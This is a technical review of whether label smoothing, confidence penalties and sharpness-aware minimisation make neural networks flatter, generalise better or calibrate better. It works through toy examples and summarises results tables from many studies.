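largest Jacobian norm ≥ (distance between targets − 2ℓ) / (distance between inputs) − V

for the pair of images that gives the largest ratio. V measures how much the Jacobian varies close to the training points. As training reduces ℓ, the bound rises, and it rises less if the targets are closer together.

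The Jacobian is linked to the Hessian through the Gauss-Newton matrix. In a chain of three weights with output w₃w₂w₁x, the derivative with respect to w₁ is w₃w₂x, where w₃w₂ is the input-output Jacobian of the last two layers. Deep networks follow the same pattern, so the Gauss-Newton matrix contains the Jacobians of all layers after the first. A network that becomes more sensitive to its inputs will therefore usually also become more sensitive to its weights, which raises the sharpness.

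MacDonald and colleagues assume this link rather than prove it, because other factors can break it. One is the curvature of the loss with respect to the logits, which shrinks as the model grows more confident. This shrinkage eventually outweighs the growth of the Jacobian, which accounts for the reversal over 90 epochs.

The toy network from the previous section, whose logit gap is the product of three equal weights, shows a similar reversal if the smoothing is strong. With hard labels, its sharpness rises to 0.51 and then falls almost to zero. With ε = 0.75 and two classes, training stops at a probability of 0.625, where the sharpness is 0.29. With ε = 0.1, the usual amount of smoothing, it stops at a sharpness of 0.60, which is higher than the network ever reaches with hard labels.

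High confidence shrinks both the measured Jacobian and the measured sharpness, so their agreement is also less impressive than it looks. MacDonald and colleagues plot the Jacobian of the probabilities, not of the logits, so it includes the derivative of softmax, diag(p) − ppᵀ. The same matrix gives the curvature of the loss in the logits, and it shrinks as confidence rises.

That is why the Jacobian of the hard-label network also fell to zero late in training. The network was still sensitive to its inputs, since its probabilities had to change between a cat and a dog. But they changed abruptly somewhere between the training images, and the Jacobian was measured only at the images themselves.

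### When the Jacobian and the sharpness part ways

The bound suggests that moving the inputs closer together should also increase sharpening. MacDonald and colleagues tested this by multiplying all the inputs to a small network by 0.5, 1 or 1.5. The smallest inputs made the Jacobian grow fastest but the sharpness grow least. Shrinking the inputs shrinks the signals entering each layer, and the derivative of a layer's output with respect to its weights is proportional to those signals.

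Mason-Williams and colleagues trained small networks to separate points on an inner circle from points on an outer one, and varied the inner circle's radius to move the two classes closer together without shrinking the data. Every network classified all the training and test points correctly, but sharpness increased as the circles got closer, even by measures that rescaling the layers does not change. This fits the Jacobian account, since a narrower gap between the classes requires a steeper function.

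Confidence might also explain the result. All the networks in that experiment trained for 300 epochs, and a harder boundary could leave a network less certain after the same amount of training. Measures that are unaffected by rescaling the layers can still depend on confidence.

### With weight decay, only SAM lowered final sharpness

MacDonald and colleagues also compared label smoothing with data augmentation, SAM and mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. They trained each network for 90 epochs with a weight decay of 0.0005. They included weight decay because without it the Hessian often collapsed to zero along with the training loss, which would have made sharpness comparisons unreliable.

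For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, only SAM lowered the final sharpness. All four methods lowered the input-output Jacobian, at least as their strength first increased from zero. Label smoothing can therefore make a network less sensitive to its inputs without leading it to a flatter minimum.

Across these runs, the Jacobian norm tracked the generalisation gap much better than sharpness did. The gap was the difference between training and test loss, which depends on confidence, and for label smoothing it was computed with the smoothed loss. Suppose two ten-class networks both classify all their training images and 90% of their test images correctly. One always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9999, and the other always gives it 0.91, the best output for ε = 0.1. The first has a gap of 1.14 in plain cross-entropy, and the second has a gap of 0.41 in the smoothed loss. Label smoothing would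 seem to have cut the generalisation gap by almost two thirds, even though both networks have the same test accuracy.

They also prove that a network which fits its training data will have outputs close to the true function on new data if its Jacobian is small and varies little around the training points. The bound on the error shrinks slowly, roughly as N^(−1/d) for N examples from data with d intrinsic dimensions. If d is 20, ten times as much data reduces the bound by only about 11%. They did not calculate the bound for any real network, so the result supports the idea that the Jacobian matters but does not show how much.

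MacDonald and colleagues' result for SAM conflicts with that of Mason-Williams and colleagues, who found that SAM often led to sharper minima. Different baselines could explain this. MacDonald and colleagues used weight decay in every run, whereas Mason-Williams and colleagues used no regularisation in their baseline, so high confidence could have made that baseline look flat. The two groups also used different measures of sharpness.

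### Why noise tests can favour softened networks

When noise makes a prediction wrong, cross-entropy rises more for a confident network than for a softened one (see the previous section). The noise tests in *Deep Mutual Learning* and CPR measured the rise in loss, so a softened network could look flatter even if noise caused just as many errors.

Suppose two ten-class networks classify every training image correctly, one with a probability of 0.9999 for the labelled class and the other with 0.91. Their logit gaps are 11.4 and 4.5. Adding noise to the weights then swaps the labelled logit with a wrong one on 5% of the images, so both networks' accuracy falls to 95%. The loss on each of those images rises by the logit gap, so the average loss rises by 0.57 for the more confident network and 0.23 for the less confident one.

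Small amounts of noise have the opposite effect. If the noise only shrinks every logit gap by 1, the predictions stay the same and the confident network's loss barely changes.

| Effect of the noise | Rise in loss, confident network | Rise in loss, softened network | Rise in error, both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every logit gap shrinks by 1 | 0.0002 | 0.14 | 0 points |
| 5% of predictions flip | 0.57 | 0.23 | 5 points |

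The ranking can therefore depend on how much noise the researchers add. The network that makes more mistakes can even have the smaller rise in loss. If noise flipped only 3% of the confident network's predictions, its loss would rise by 0.34, compared with 0.23 for the softened network with 5% flipped.

The published noise tests may still be right. Networks trained with a penalty may make fewer mistakes when noise disturbs their weights, but we can't establish this from a plot of the loss alone.

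### How to compare networks fairly

One remedy is to divide the more confident network's logits by a constant temperature T before measuring sharpness, with T chosen so that both networks have the same average output entropy on the training data. In the example above, T = 2.53 reduces the gap from 11.4 to 4.5. The 5% of flipped predictions then raise the loss by 0.23 in both networks.

Measured sharpness needs a separate correction for the size of the weights. The toy network has a logit gap of 1.73 when all three weights are 1.2, and a gap of 8 when all three are 2. Dividing the larger gap by 4.63 makes the predictions identical, but the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix still differs, at 0.80 for the first network and 0.29 for the second, because a shift of fixed size is a smaller fraction of a larger weight. If each shift is proportional to its weight, the eigenvalue is 1.15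 for both networks.

Andriushchenko and colleagues scale the shifts in this way and handle confidence with logit normalisation, which divides the logits for each input by their standard deviation across the classes. The three sets of logits for the cat picture (2, 1, 0; 4, 2, 0; and 10, 5, 0) all become 2.45, 1.22 and 0, which gives probabilities of 0.72, 0.21 and 0.06. Normalisation requires no fitting, but it also removes real differences between inputs that are easy and hard for the network. Using a single temperature for the whole network mostly preserves these differences.

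Normalising sharpness can change the result of a comparison. Among 56 image classifiers, normalised sharpness clearly separated networks trained with dropout or stochastic depth (which skips random layers) from the rest, but raw sharpness did not. Test error did not show a matching difference between the two groups, so the effect on sharpness did not predict accuracy.

A simpler remedy is to count the predictions that the noise changes, since dividing all the logits by a constant cannot affect this count. *Normalized Flat Minima* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2019) provides theoretical support. It starts from a PAC-Bayesian bound, which limits a network's error on new data using its training error under random changes to the weights. The bound's flatness term is the rise in training error caused by those changes, and the paper mainly analyses the 0–1 loss, which counts mistakes and ignores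 confidence.

The bound also contains a penalty that depends on the size of the weights relative to the noise, so Tsuzuku and colleagues again scale the noise to the weights. They tested the resulting measure on networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different proportions of random labels. Its correlation with the generalisation gap was 0.91, compared with 0.71 for a measure based on the trace of the Hessian.

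Counting errors misses the effect of very small noise, which changes no predictions. The best comparison would therefore plot the error rate over a range of noise levels and add the temperature-matched loss to show smaller effects. Neither *Deep Mutual Learning* nor CPR made this comparison.

### Few recent measurements

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have added little direct evidence, and none seems to isolate the effect of label smoothing or a confidence penalty on the sharpness of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Liu and colleagues proved that sharpness doesn't vanish under label smoothing. They plotted the largest eigenvalue during training for a narrow network, but for label smoothing they plotted only the loss. An earlier comparison by Andriushchenko and colleagues included 71 fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. These versions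 differed in label smoothing, learning rate and several other settings, and the published analysis doesn't separate the effects of each.

The closest recent measurement comes from adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs altered to mislead it. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) compared the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues of several methods on CIFAR-10. A loss that trades off accuracy on clean images against robustness gave much smaller eigenvalues than ordinary adversarial training. Soft labels, according to the paper, have a different effect. They make the loss change more slowly, but as with the gradient norms of Pereyra and colleagues, a smaller slope doesn't imply smaller curvature.

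*Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) studies random label noise in a model simple enough to solve exactly. In this model, sharpness depends mainly on how unequal the noise is across output directions, and very unequal noise can make the solution arbitrarily sharp. This qualifies Damian and colleagues' result that label noise favours flat minima, but both results concern random labels rather than fixed soft targets.

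The most informative work on transformers starts from SAM's sharpness penalty rather than from entropy penalties or label smoothing. To study how SAM reduces sharpness, Singh, Mobahi and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding spurious sharpness minimization broadens applicability of SAM*, split the gradient of this penalty into two parts that match the two terms of the Hessian. The "logit path" comes from the Gauss-Newton matrix, and the "functional path" comes from the second derivatives of the network. Both parts were of similar size for most of training in image transformers, but the logit path dominated almost from the start in language models.

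Singh and colleagues note that a network can reduce the Gauss-Newton term by becoming overconfident, whether its answers are right or wrong, and call this a "simple but spurious" way to lower sharpness. SAM gave their language models a worse validation loss than AdamW, a standard optimiser, despite using more computation per step. When they removed the logit path from SAM's update, the modified method did better than AdamW. This fits the idea that lower sharpness helps only when it comes from the right source, though the experiment did not measure whether SAM had made the language models overconfident.

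SAM doesn't always raise confidence. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) argues that SAM restrains overconfident predictions and supports the assumptions behind its proof with measurements on image classifiers. Low confidence and low sharpness can occur together if training also makes the logits less sensitive to the weights.

Measuring the effect of an output penalty would be especially useful in language models. They often assign even the most likely next word a probability below one half, where a further drop in confidence can lower the curvature in the logits instead of raising it. The penalty could raise or lower the sharpness of the whole network, depending on how many words the model predicts with near certainty.

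## Do the penalties improve accuracy on new data, and is flatness the reason?

Label smoothing usually makes an image classifier more accurate, with gains of 0.1 to 1.7 percentage points in recent tests. The confidence penalty gave small gains on several tasks in 2017. Flatness explains neither result well. Some very flat networks fail on new data, and the flatness measures that best predict performance either depend on the network's confidence or need a correction for it.

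### The first benchmarks

The table shows test results from Pereyra and colleagues. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per word, so lower is better. BLEU measures a translation's overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

| Task and measure | Without penalty | Label smoothing | Confidence penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, error | 1.28% | 1.23% | 1.17% |
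| CIFAR-10, error | 7.04% | 6.89% | 6.77% |
| Penn Treebank, perplexity | 78.4 | 76.6 | 74.7 |
| TIMIT speech, phoneme error | 23.2% | 21.6% | 22.0% |
| English to German without dropout, BLEU | 21.24 | 22.42 | 22.52 |
| English to German with dropout, BLEU | 23.41 | 23.52 | 23.4 |

On the Penn Treebank, the confidence penalty raised the geometric mean probability of the correct next word from 1.28% to 1.34%. A better architecture helped more. A recurrent highway network from the same period reached 1.52% (a perplexity of 66.0) with 24 million weights, compared with 66 million in the penalised network.

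On CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, label smoothing reduced the number of errors by 15 and the confidence penalty reduced it by 27, but the paper does not report how much results varied between runs. The MNIST differences are about as large as the stated uncertainty of 0.06 points. The speech results are more convincing, at least for label smoothing, which reduced the error by 1.6 points, with standard errors of 0.2 to 0.4.

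The penalties helped much less when combined with other regularisers. Each added more than 1 BLEU point to the translation system without dropout, but about 0.1 points or nothing with it. The CIFAR-10 results come from training without data augmentation. With augmentation, neither the confidence penalty nor dropout helped.

Label smoothing also brought only a small improvement at first, lowering the error on ImageNet by about 0.2 percentage points in *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision*.

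### Recent image classifiers

Zhou and colleagues' more recent table of accuracies includes MaxSup (their replacement for label smoothing) and the logit penalty (an older method that penalises the length of the whole logit vector). Standard deviations between runs were 0.06 to 0.25 points.

| Network and dataset | Without penalty | Label smoothing | MaxSup | Logit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.09 | 69.54 | 69.96 | 68.48 |
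| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.41 | 76.91 | 77.69 | 76.73 |
| ResNet-101, ImageNet | 75.96 | 77.37 | 78.18 | 77.20 |
| MobileNetV2, ImageNet | 71.40 | 71.61 | 72.08 | 71.13 |
| DeiT-Small, ImageNet | 74.39 | 76.08 | 76.49 | – |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 76.16 | 77.05 | 77.82 | 76.41 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 78.69 | 78.88 | 79.15 | 78.90 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-100 | 79.11 | 79.19 | 79.41 | 78.89 |
| MobileNetV2, CIFAR-100 | 68.06 | 69.65 | 69.88 | 69.46 |

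Label smoothing helped in all nine cases, by 0.8 points on average. Two of the largest gains may overstate its usual benefit. Without a penalty, ResNet-101 did worse on ImageNet than the smaller ResNet-50, so its baseline was probably weak. DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, was trained without mixup or the similar CutMix, which are both part of its usual recipe. As with dropout in translation, a penalty can help more when other regularisation is missing.

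MaxSup addresses the problem that label smoothing lowers the labelled logit even when the network has the example wrong. Its loss is

H(q, p) + α(z_max − z̄)

where z_max is the highest logit and z̄ is the average. Label smoothing has the same form, with the labelled logit in place of z_max. Take a picture of a cat for which a three-class network produces the logits 1 for cat, 2 for dog and 0 for rabbit. With α = 0.1, the label smoothing term pushes the cat logit down with a strength of 0.067 and the other two up with a strength of 0.033. MaxSup pushes the dog logit down instead, and the cat logit up.

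MaxSup beat label smoothing in every row, by 0.5 points on average. Flatness does not easily explain this difference. If the labelled logit is the highest one for every training example, the two losses are identical, and so are their minima and the curvature around them. Any difference in accuracy has to come from examples that the network gets wrong, either during training or at the end of it. Training with the two losses could still lead to different minima of the same surface, one flatter than the other, but Zhou and colleagues did not measure flatness.

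### Flatness scores that predict the generalisation gap

Some recent work does support a link between flatness and performance. Taleghani, Mohammadi and Marchetti (2026), in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models*, derive an exact score for the last layer of a convolutional network. In simplified form, it is the average over inputs of

‖φ‖² Σₜ ‖kₜ‖² pₜ(1 − pₜ)

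where φ is the vector of features entering the last layer, kₜ holds the weights for class t, and pₜ is the probability of that class. The sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ) is the trace of the logit curvature matrix A from the section on theory. Multiplying by the squared weights makes the score insensitive to the rescaling of layers that Dinh and colleagues described. A lower score means a flatter minimum.

They trained 84 versions of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different optimisers, learning rates and batch sizes. Networks with lower scores tended to have smaller generalisation gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.76. The linear correlation was 0.58, so the score accounted for about a third of the variation in the gap. The rank correlation was weaker for two other architectures, at 0.44 for DenseNet-121 and only 0.12 for VGG-16.

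The factor pₜ(1 − pₜ) makes the score unsuitable for judging output penalties. Suppose two ten-class networks have the same features and predict the same classes, so they make the same mistakes. One gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9999, and the other, at the label smoothing optimum, gives it 0.91. The sum of pₜ(1 − pₜ) over the classes is about 850 times larger for the smoothed network. Its last-layer weights are smaller by a factor of 2.5, and their squares by a factor of 6.4, so its score is about 130 times higher.

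Taleghani and colleagues found a similar reversal when they trained networks with four kinds of data augmentation, 20 times each. Flatter networks generalised better within each group, but the group trained without augmentation had the lowest sharpness score and by far the worst accuracy.

| Augmentation | Test accuracy | Flatness score | Rank correlation of score and gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 2.51 | 0.58 |
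| Crops and flips | 82.1% | 4.33 | 0.69 |
| AutoAugment | 82.2% | 4.69 | 0.70 |
| Mixup | 80.6% | 5.04 | 0.73 |

They also propose the score as a rule for stopping training. In 40 runs, the usual rule, based on validation loss, stopped training after 40 epochs on average, with 79.7% accuracy. The flatness rule never triggered, so those runs continued to the limit of 100 epochs and reached 81.6%, with a score 40% lower. Longer training alone could have produced both the higher accuracy and the lower score. Taleghani and colleagues themselves attribute the fall in the Hessian trace during training mainly to rising confidence.

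### A measure that needs calibration

Shoham, Mor-Yosef and Avron (2025), in *Flatness After All?*, argue that flatness does matter, but that the largest eigenvalue and the trace are the wrong ways to measure it. They propose the soft rank of the Hessian, which for eigenvalues hᵢ and a weight decay of strength λ is

Σᵢ hᵢ / (hᵢ + λ)

An eigenvalue far above λ adds almost 1 to the sum, and one far below λ adds almost nothing. With λ = 0.001, the eigenvalues 10, 0.1 and 0.00001 add 0.9999, 0.99 and 0.01. Doubling the largest one would double the sharpness but leave the soft rank almost unchanged. The soft rank roughly counts the directions in weight space that the data constrain more strongly than the weight decay does.

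The measure comes from a classical result about fitting models to large samples. If a model is calibrated and its errors and confidence are unrelated to the derivatives of its outputs, the expected gap between test and training loss is approximately the soft rank divided by the number of training examples. A soft rank of 2,000 with 20,000 examples would give a gap of about 0.1.

Shoham and colleagues tested this on small networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The soft rank had a Kendall correlation of 0.84 with the generalisation gap, so it put about 92% of pairs of networks in the right order. The trace had a correlation of 0.28 and the largest eigenvalue only 0.08, which is close to chance. The networks also differed in architecture and in the number of training examples, so part of the 0.84 may reflect that harder tasks and smaller training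 sets widen the gap.

If a model is not calibrated, we have to multiply the predicted gap by the ratio of the model's squared error to its uncertainty, 1 − Σₖ pₖ², with both averaged over new data. A two-class network that is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident has a squared error of 0.18 and an uncertainty of 0.18, so the ratio is 1. If it keeps the same accuracy but is always 99.9% confident, the squared error rises only to 0.20 while the uncertainty falls to 0.002, so the ratio is 100. The training data don't reveal this problem, because the ratio there is only 0.001 if the confident network gets every training example right.

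This formula suggests that an output penalty could shrink the predicted gap while making the minimum sharper. If a penalty lowered the confidence in this example from 99.9% to 90% and left the network's derivatives unchanged, every eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix would rise by a factor of 90. The soft rank would rise by at most the same factor, but the ratio would fall by a factor of 100, so the predicted gap would shrink. That gap is in the loss, however, and accuracy would still be 90%.

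Shoham and colleagues found that the soft rank predicted the gap better when networks were well calibrated, and less well the more they overfitted. This fits Qiao and Wang's proof that flatness restricts a network only where its predictions remain uncertain.

### Comparisons across many networks

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested whether sharpness correlates highly with test error, or at least whether the flattest networks all do well, even if some sharp ones do too. They found neither pattern in any of their settings, even with the corrections for weight size and confidence described earlier.

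The 56 vision transformers had ImageNet test errors from 21.8% to 37.2%, a range wide enough to show whether a measure predicts error. Among the versions of CLIP, sharpness did not predict which ones did best on ImageNet, and the flatter versions tended to do worse on drawings and other unusual images. Versions fine-tuned with high learning rates were flatter but had lost more of CLIP's original general features.

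A third test used 50 copies of the language model BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random seed, which affected the classifier's starting weights and the order of the data. They were about equally accurate on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy varied widely on sentences designed to expose shortcuts. The correlation between sharpness and error never exceeded 0.04.

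Smaller networks on CIFAR-10 gave a more mixed result. Among 200 ResNets, sharper networks had higher test error, but only within groups that shared the same augmentation and mixup settings. Across all groups, the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the sharpness measure and −0.36 with another. Networks trained with and without an output penalty also form separate groups, so a correlation within either group does not show that flatness explains the difference between the two groups.

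Andriushchenko and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to doubt that one measure could suit every task. In a simple linear model whose weights are products of two factors, the average form of their sharpness equals the sum of the absolute weights, and the worst-case form equals the largest absolute weight. The solution (1, 0, 0, 0) scores 1 on both, while (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) scores 2 on the average form and 0.5 on the worst-case form. The average form therefore favours solutions that rely on few inputs, and the worst-case form favours solutions that spread the weight evenly. Which kind generalises better depends on the data.

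### Flat networks that fail on new data

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) prove, in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, that the flattest networks with one hidden layer can generalise badly. This is more damaging to the flatness account than a weak correlation, which can arise because some sharp networks generalise well. In their example, each input is a list of 1s and −1s, and the label is the product of the first two numbers, so the network has to learn to ignore the rest.

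The experiments measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian and compared four architectures that differ only in details. The networks were trained on 100 examples of 30 numbers each.

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest solutions generalise? | Did training with SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| Without biases | Yes | Yes |
| With biases | No | No |
| With simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
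| With simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

Biases, which are constants added to the hidden units' inputs, make memorisation easy because suitable values let each unit respond to only one training example. Such a network gets every training example right but outputs zero for the other billion or so inputs. Another solution uses four hidden units that read only the first two numbers of the input, and it is right on every input. Both solutions reach the lowest possible trace, about 22, so flatness cannot distinguish them.

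For the network with biases, SAM found a flatter solution than gradient descent with weight decay did, but that solution performed much worse on new inputs. With layer normalisation, which rescales each input's hidden signals to a fixed length, SAM found the solution that generalises, even though equally flat memorising solutions exist. Wen and colleagues conclude that SAM must do something useful besides lowering sharpness.

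Their main proofs use squared loss, but they extend the results to logistic loss with label smoothing. Label smoothing gives every lowest-loss solution the same confidence on the training data, so high confidence cannot be what makes the memorising solution flat. Even with label smoothing, then, a network that generalises poorly can look flat for other reasons.

Harwani (2026), in *Do Flatter Minima Drive Better Generalization?*, tested whether flatness improves accuracy on new data by studying grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but succeeds on new data only much later, often suddenly. Small transformers learned to add two numbers modulo 97 or 113, training on 30% of the possible pairs. Weight decay is known to trigger the late improvement. If flatness can also trigger it, SAM, which seeks flat minima, should do so without weight decay.

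None of the 180 runs with SAM alone generalised, whereas 99% of the 200 runs with weight decay did. Most of the runs with weight decay also used SAM. The table shows averages for a one-layer transformer trained to add modulo 113, with the smallest SAM radius.

| Training | Largest Hessian eigenvalue | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 0.0021 | 31% |
| SAM | 0.0007 | 31% |
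| Weight decay | 0.055 | 100% |

Low measured sharpness was clearly not enough to ensure good accuracy on new data, but much of that low sharpness may be due to the networks' confidence. The first two groups trained on plain cross-entropy with no limit on the size of the weights, and even the unregularised networks were 26 times flatter than those with weight decay. Harwani points out that another flatness measure changes with confidence while the predicted classes stay the same. The same is true of the largest Hessian eigenvalue, so we can't tell from this experiment whether flatness would help among networks of equal confidence.

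SAM helped when combined with weight decay, which then triggered the change in as little as a quarter of the epochs. Each SAM step needs an extra gradient, so the combination would cut computation by about half at best.

To explain this, Harwani uses the same product task as Wen and colleagues. With 100 examples, 30 numbers per input and a suitable scale, the memorising network and the general one both have a trace of 32. The squared length of the weight vector is 87,200 for the memorising network and 16 for the general one, so weight decay strongly favours the general solution. The theorem also shows that, at certain scales, the memorising solution is stable under gradient descent but unstable under SAM. SAM can then help the network leave a solution that weight decay already penalises heavily.

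### Tolerance of wrong labels

If flatness doesn't explain the gains, label errors might. Redrawing a tenth of the labels at random gives, on average, the smoothed target for ε = 0.1, so label smoothing suits a dataset with about that many errors. A network trained on hard labels can memorise the errors with full confidence, and smoothing weakens the pressure to do so.

On this account, both the gains and the best value of ε should grow with the share of wrong or ambiguous labels. The flatness account predicts neither. The gains Pereyra and colleagues reported loosely fit the first account. They were tiny for handwritten digits, which are mostly unambiguous, and larger in language modelling, where several next words could be right. But the best ε was 0.1 for both tasks, when it should have been higher for language modelling.

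In their language modelling experiment, random labels lowered perplexity from 78.4 to 77.7. Extra label errors can't compensate for existing ones, so at least this gain must have another cause.

The protection against a wrong label is also weak early on. If a network gives the true class a probability of 0.91 and the wrongly labelled class 0.01, cross-entropy pushes the wrong class's logit up with a strength of 0.99 under a hard label and 0.90 under a smoothed one. Smoothing therefore slows memorisation of the wrong label by only about a tenth, though it stops the push once the wrong class's probability reaches 0.91.

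Comparing label smoothing with MaxSup could test this explanation. In the same situation, MaxSup would raise the push to 1.00 because it lowers the highest logit, which belongs to the true class. The behaviour that Zhou and colleagues call error amplification helps when the label is wrong. If tolerance of wrong labels were the main benefit, label smoothing should beat MaxSup on badly labelled data. Zhou and colleagues expect MaxSup to be more robust to label noise, but the comparisons in the table above used the standard labels.

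The effects of label errors and flatness are hard to separate completely. When Taleghani and colleagues randomly corrupted up to 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels, networks trained on more wrong labels had higher sharpness scores. A penalty that kept a network from memorising the wrong labels could therefore improve accuracy and lower the sharpness score, without flatness causing the improvement.

### Bounded logits, tight clusters and the Jacobian

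Output penalties also stop the logits from growing without limit. If this alone explained any gain in accuracy, other methods that keep logits small should help about equally, even if they make the minimum sharper. Granziol's experiments with weight decay, in which accuracy and sharpness rose together, fit this explanation better than the flatness account. Zhou and colleagues' results with the logit penalty fit it poorly, because that penalty limits the logits directly but lowered accuracy in three of the eight cases they tested and beat label smoothing in only one, by 0.02 points.

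Label smoothing pulls the features of images in the same class closer together, which could also improve accuracy by making the classes easier to separate. But it should then discard differences within a class that might matter for another task, an effect that wouldn't follow from flatness. Zhou and colleagues measured both effects in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To test transfer, they froze the features and trained a linear classifier on them to recognise the CIFAR-10 classes.

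| Method | Spread within classes, validation images | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 0.331 | 76.41% | 81.4% |
| Label smoothing | 0.254 | 76.91% | 74.6% |
| MaxSup | 0.300 | 77.69% | 81.0% |
| Logit penalty | 0.314 | 76.73% | 72.4% |

Label smoothing raised ImageNet accuracy by half a point but lowered transfer accuracy by almost 7 points. Tight clusters do not seem to cause the ImageNet gain, because MaxSup left the classes more spread out than label smoothing did and was more accurate on ImageNet, with almost no loss in transfer accuracy. Tightness doesn't fully explain the drop in transfer accuracy either, because the logit penalty had the worst transfer accuracy despite leaving the classes more spread out than MaxSup did.

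MaxSup also gave slightly better features for segmentation, which assigns every pixel to an object or surface. After fine-tuning on the ADE20K dataset, a DeiT-Small scored 42.1 without a penalty, 42.4 with label smoothing and 42.8 with MaxSup, on a 0-to-100 scale of overlap with the correct regions. Label smoothing did not lower the score here, perhaps because fine-tuning can change the features, whereas training a linear classifier on them leaves them fixed.

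The remaining candidate explanation is the input-output Jacobian, which MacDonald and colleagues found tracked the generalisation gap much better than sharpness did. If this explanation is right, a penalty should help to the extent that it brings the outputs for different classes closer together, regardless of curvature. Label smoothing with ε = 0.1 brings those outputs 10% closer.

The confidence penalty is harder to explain this way. At β = 0.1, the strength that worked best on CIFAR-10, its best outputs are less than 0.1% closer together than one-hot labels, yet it gave slightly lower error on that dataset than label smoothing did. If that gain was not due to chance, it probably came from the penalty's effect on examples the network had not yet fitted, where predictions are uncertain enough for the entropy term to matter.

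## Do the penalties make a classifier's confidence more trustworthy?

Label smoothing and focal loss usually bring a classifier's average confidence closer to its accuracy, but temperature scaling does this about as well and needs no retraining. Label smoothing also makes right predictions harder to tell from wrong ones by their confidence, which expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't measure. Methods that seek flat minima can improve calibration too, but there is little evidence that flatness causes the improvement.

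### Three properties that can come apart

Confidence can be trustworthy in three senses. It can match accuracy right after training, which expected calibration error (ECE) measures. It can match accuracy after temperature scaling has corrected the overall level of confidence. It can also rank predictions correctly, with higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones. Ranking matters most when a person checks the doubtful cases.

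Suppose three two-class networks each classify 100 test images and get 75 right. Each network is more confident about 50 of the images than about the other 50.

| Network | Surer half: confidence, share right | Other half: confidence, share right | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | Errors in surer half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.988, 90% | 0.692, 60% | 9% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0.80, 80% | 0.70, 70% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
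| C | 0.98, 90% | 0.94, 60% | 21% | 11% | 10% |

Network A is overconfident throughout. Halving its logits changes its confidences to 0.90 and 0.60, which match its accuracy exactly. The images keep the same order of confidence, so A still misclassifies 10% of the half with higher confidence. Network C ranks its predictions equally well, but its confidence is almost as high on the hard images as on the easy ones, and no single temperature can correct its confidence on both.

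Network B has perfect calibration but the worst ranking. A training penalty that turned A into B would look like a clear success if judged by ECE, but anyone who relied on the network's most confident answers would see twice as many mistakes.

### Calibration straight out of training

*When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports the best-known calibration results for label smoothing, comparing it with ordinary training and with temperature scaling.

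| Network and dataset | ECE, hard labels | ECE, hard labels and temperature scaling | ECE, label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, CIFAR-100 | 15.0% | 2.1% (T = 1.9) | 2.4% (ε = 0.05) |
| Inception-v4, ImageNet | 7.1% | 2.2% (T = 1.4) | 3.5% (ε = 0.1) |

Smoothing removed most of the overconfidence, and temperature scaling removed slightly more. Müller and colleagues tuned ε only lightly on ImageNet, so a better value might match temperature scaling there.

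Label smoothing has to be tuned for calibration because its formula doesn't depend on the network's accuracy. With ten classes and ε = 0.3, the target confidence is 0.73. A network that reached this target on new images and got 95% of them right would be underconfident by 22 percentage points. Temperature scaling avoids this problem by fitting the temperature T to held-out data.

To study how overconfidence develops, Mukhoti and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, cutting the learning rate after epochs 150 and 250. After the first cut, cross-entropy and expected calibration error (ECE) on the test set began to rise. The whole rise in cross-entropy came from misclassified images, because the network was assigning increasingly high probability to its wrong answers. The loss on correctly classified images kept falling.

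With focal loss, the loss on misclassified images rose much less. The last layer's weights started out larger than under cross-entropy but ended up smaller, with the order changing between epochs 150 and 250. Stopping the cross-entropy run early was a poor substitute because the checkpoint with the best ECE on validation data, though better calibrated than the final network, had a much higher test error.

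Mukhoti and colleagues concluded that focal loss calibrates networks better than cross-entropy does, with or without label smoothing. Later results confirm the advantage over plain cross-entropy, but most of it disappears after temperature scaling.

### Calibration after temperature scaling

In 2021, Wang, Feng and Zhang questioned whether penalties on confidence are worth using if temperature scaling follows. *Towards Understanding The Calibration Benefits of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (by Tan and colleagues) describes their concern that such penalties can limit how much temperature scaling improves calibration.

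Tan and colleagues trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with 16 methods and three random seeds, and measured ECE before and after temperature scaling. The table shows six of the methods. BatchEnsemble trains several networks that share most of their weights, and CSAM is a modified form of SAM.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.83% | 2.36% | 1.06% |
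| Focal loss | 95.91% | 1.16% | 1.01% |
| Mixup | 96.34% | 2.21% | 1.33% |
| BatchEnsemble | 95.92% | 1.91% | 0.41% |
| SAM | 96.91% | 0.86% | 0.52% |
| CSAM | 96.97% | 0.50% | 0.47% |

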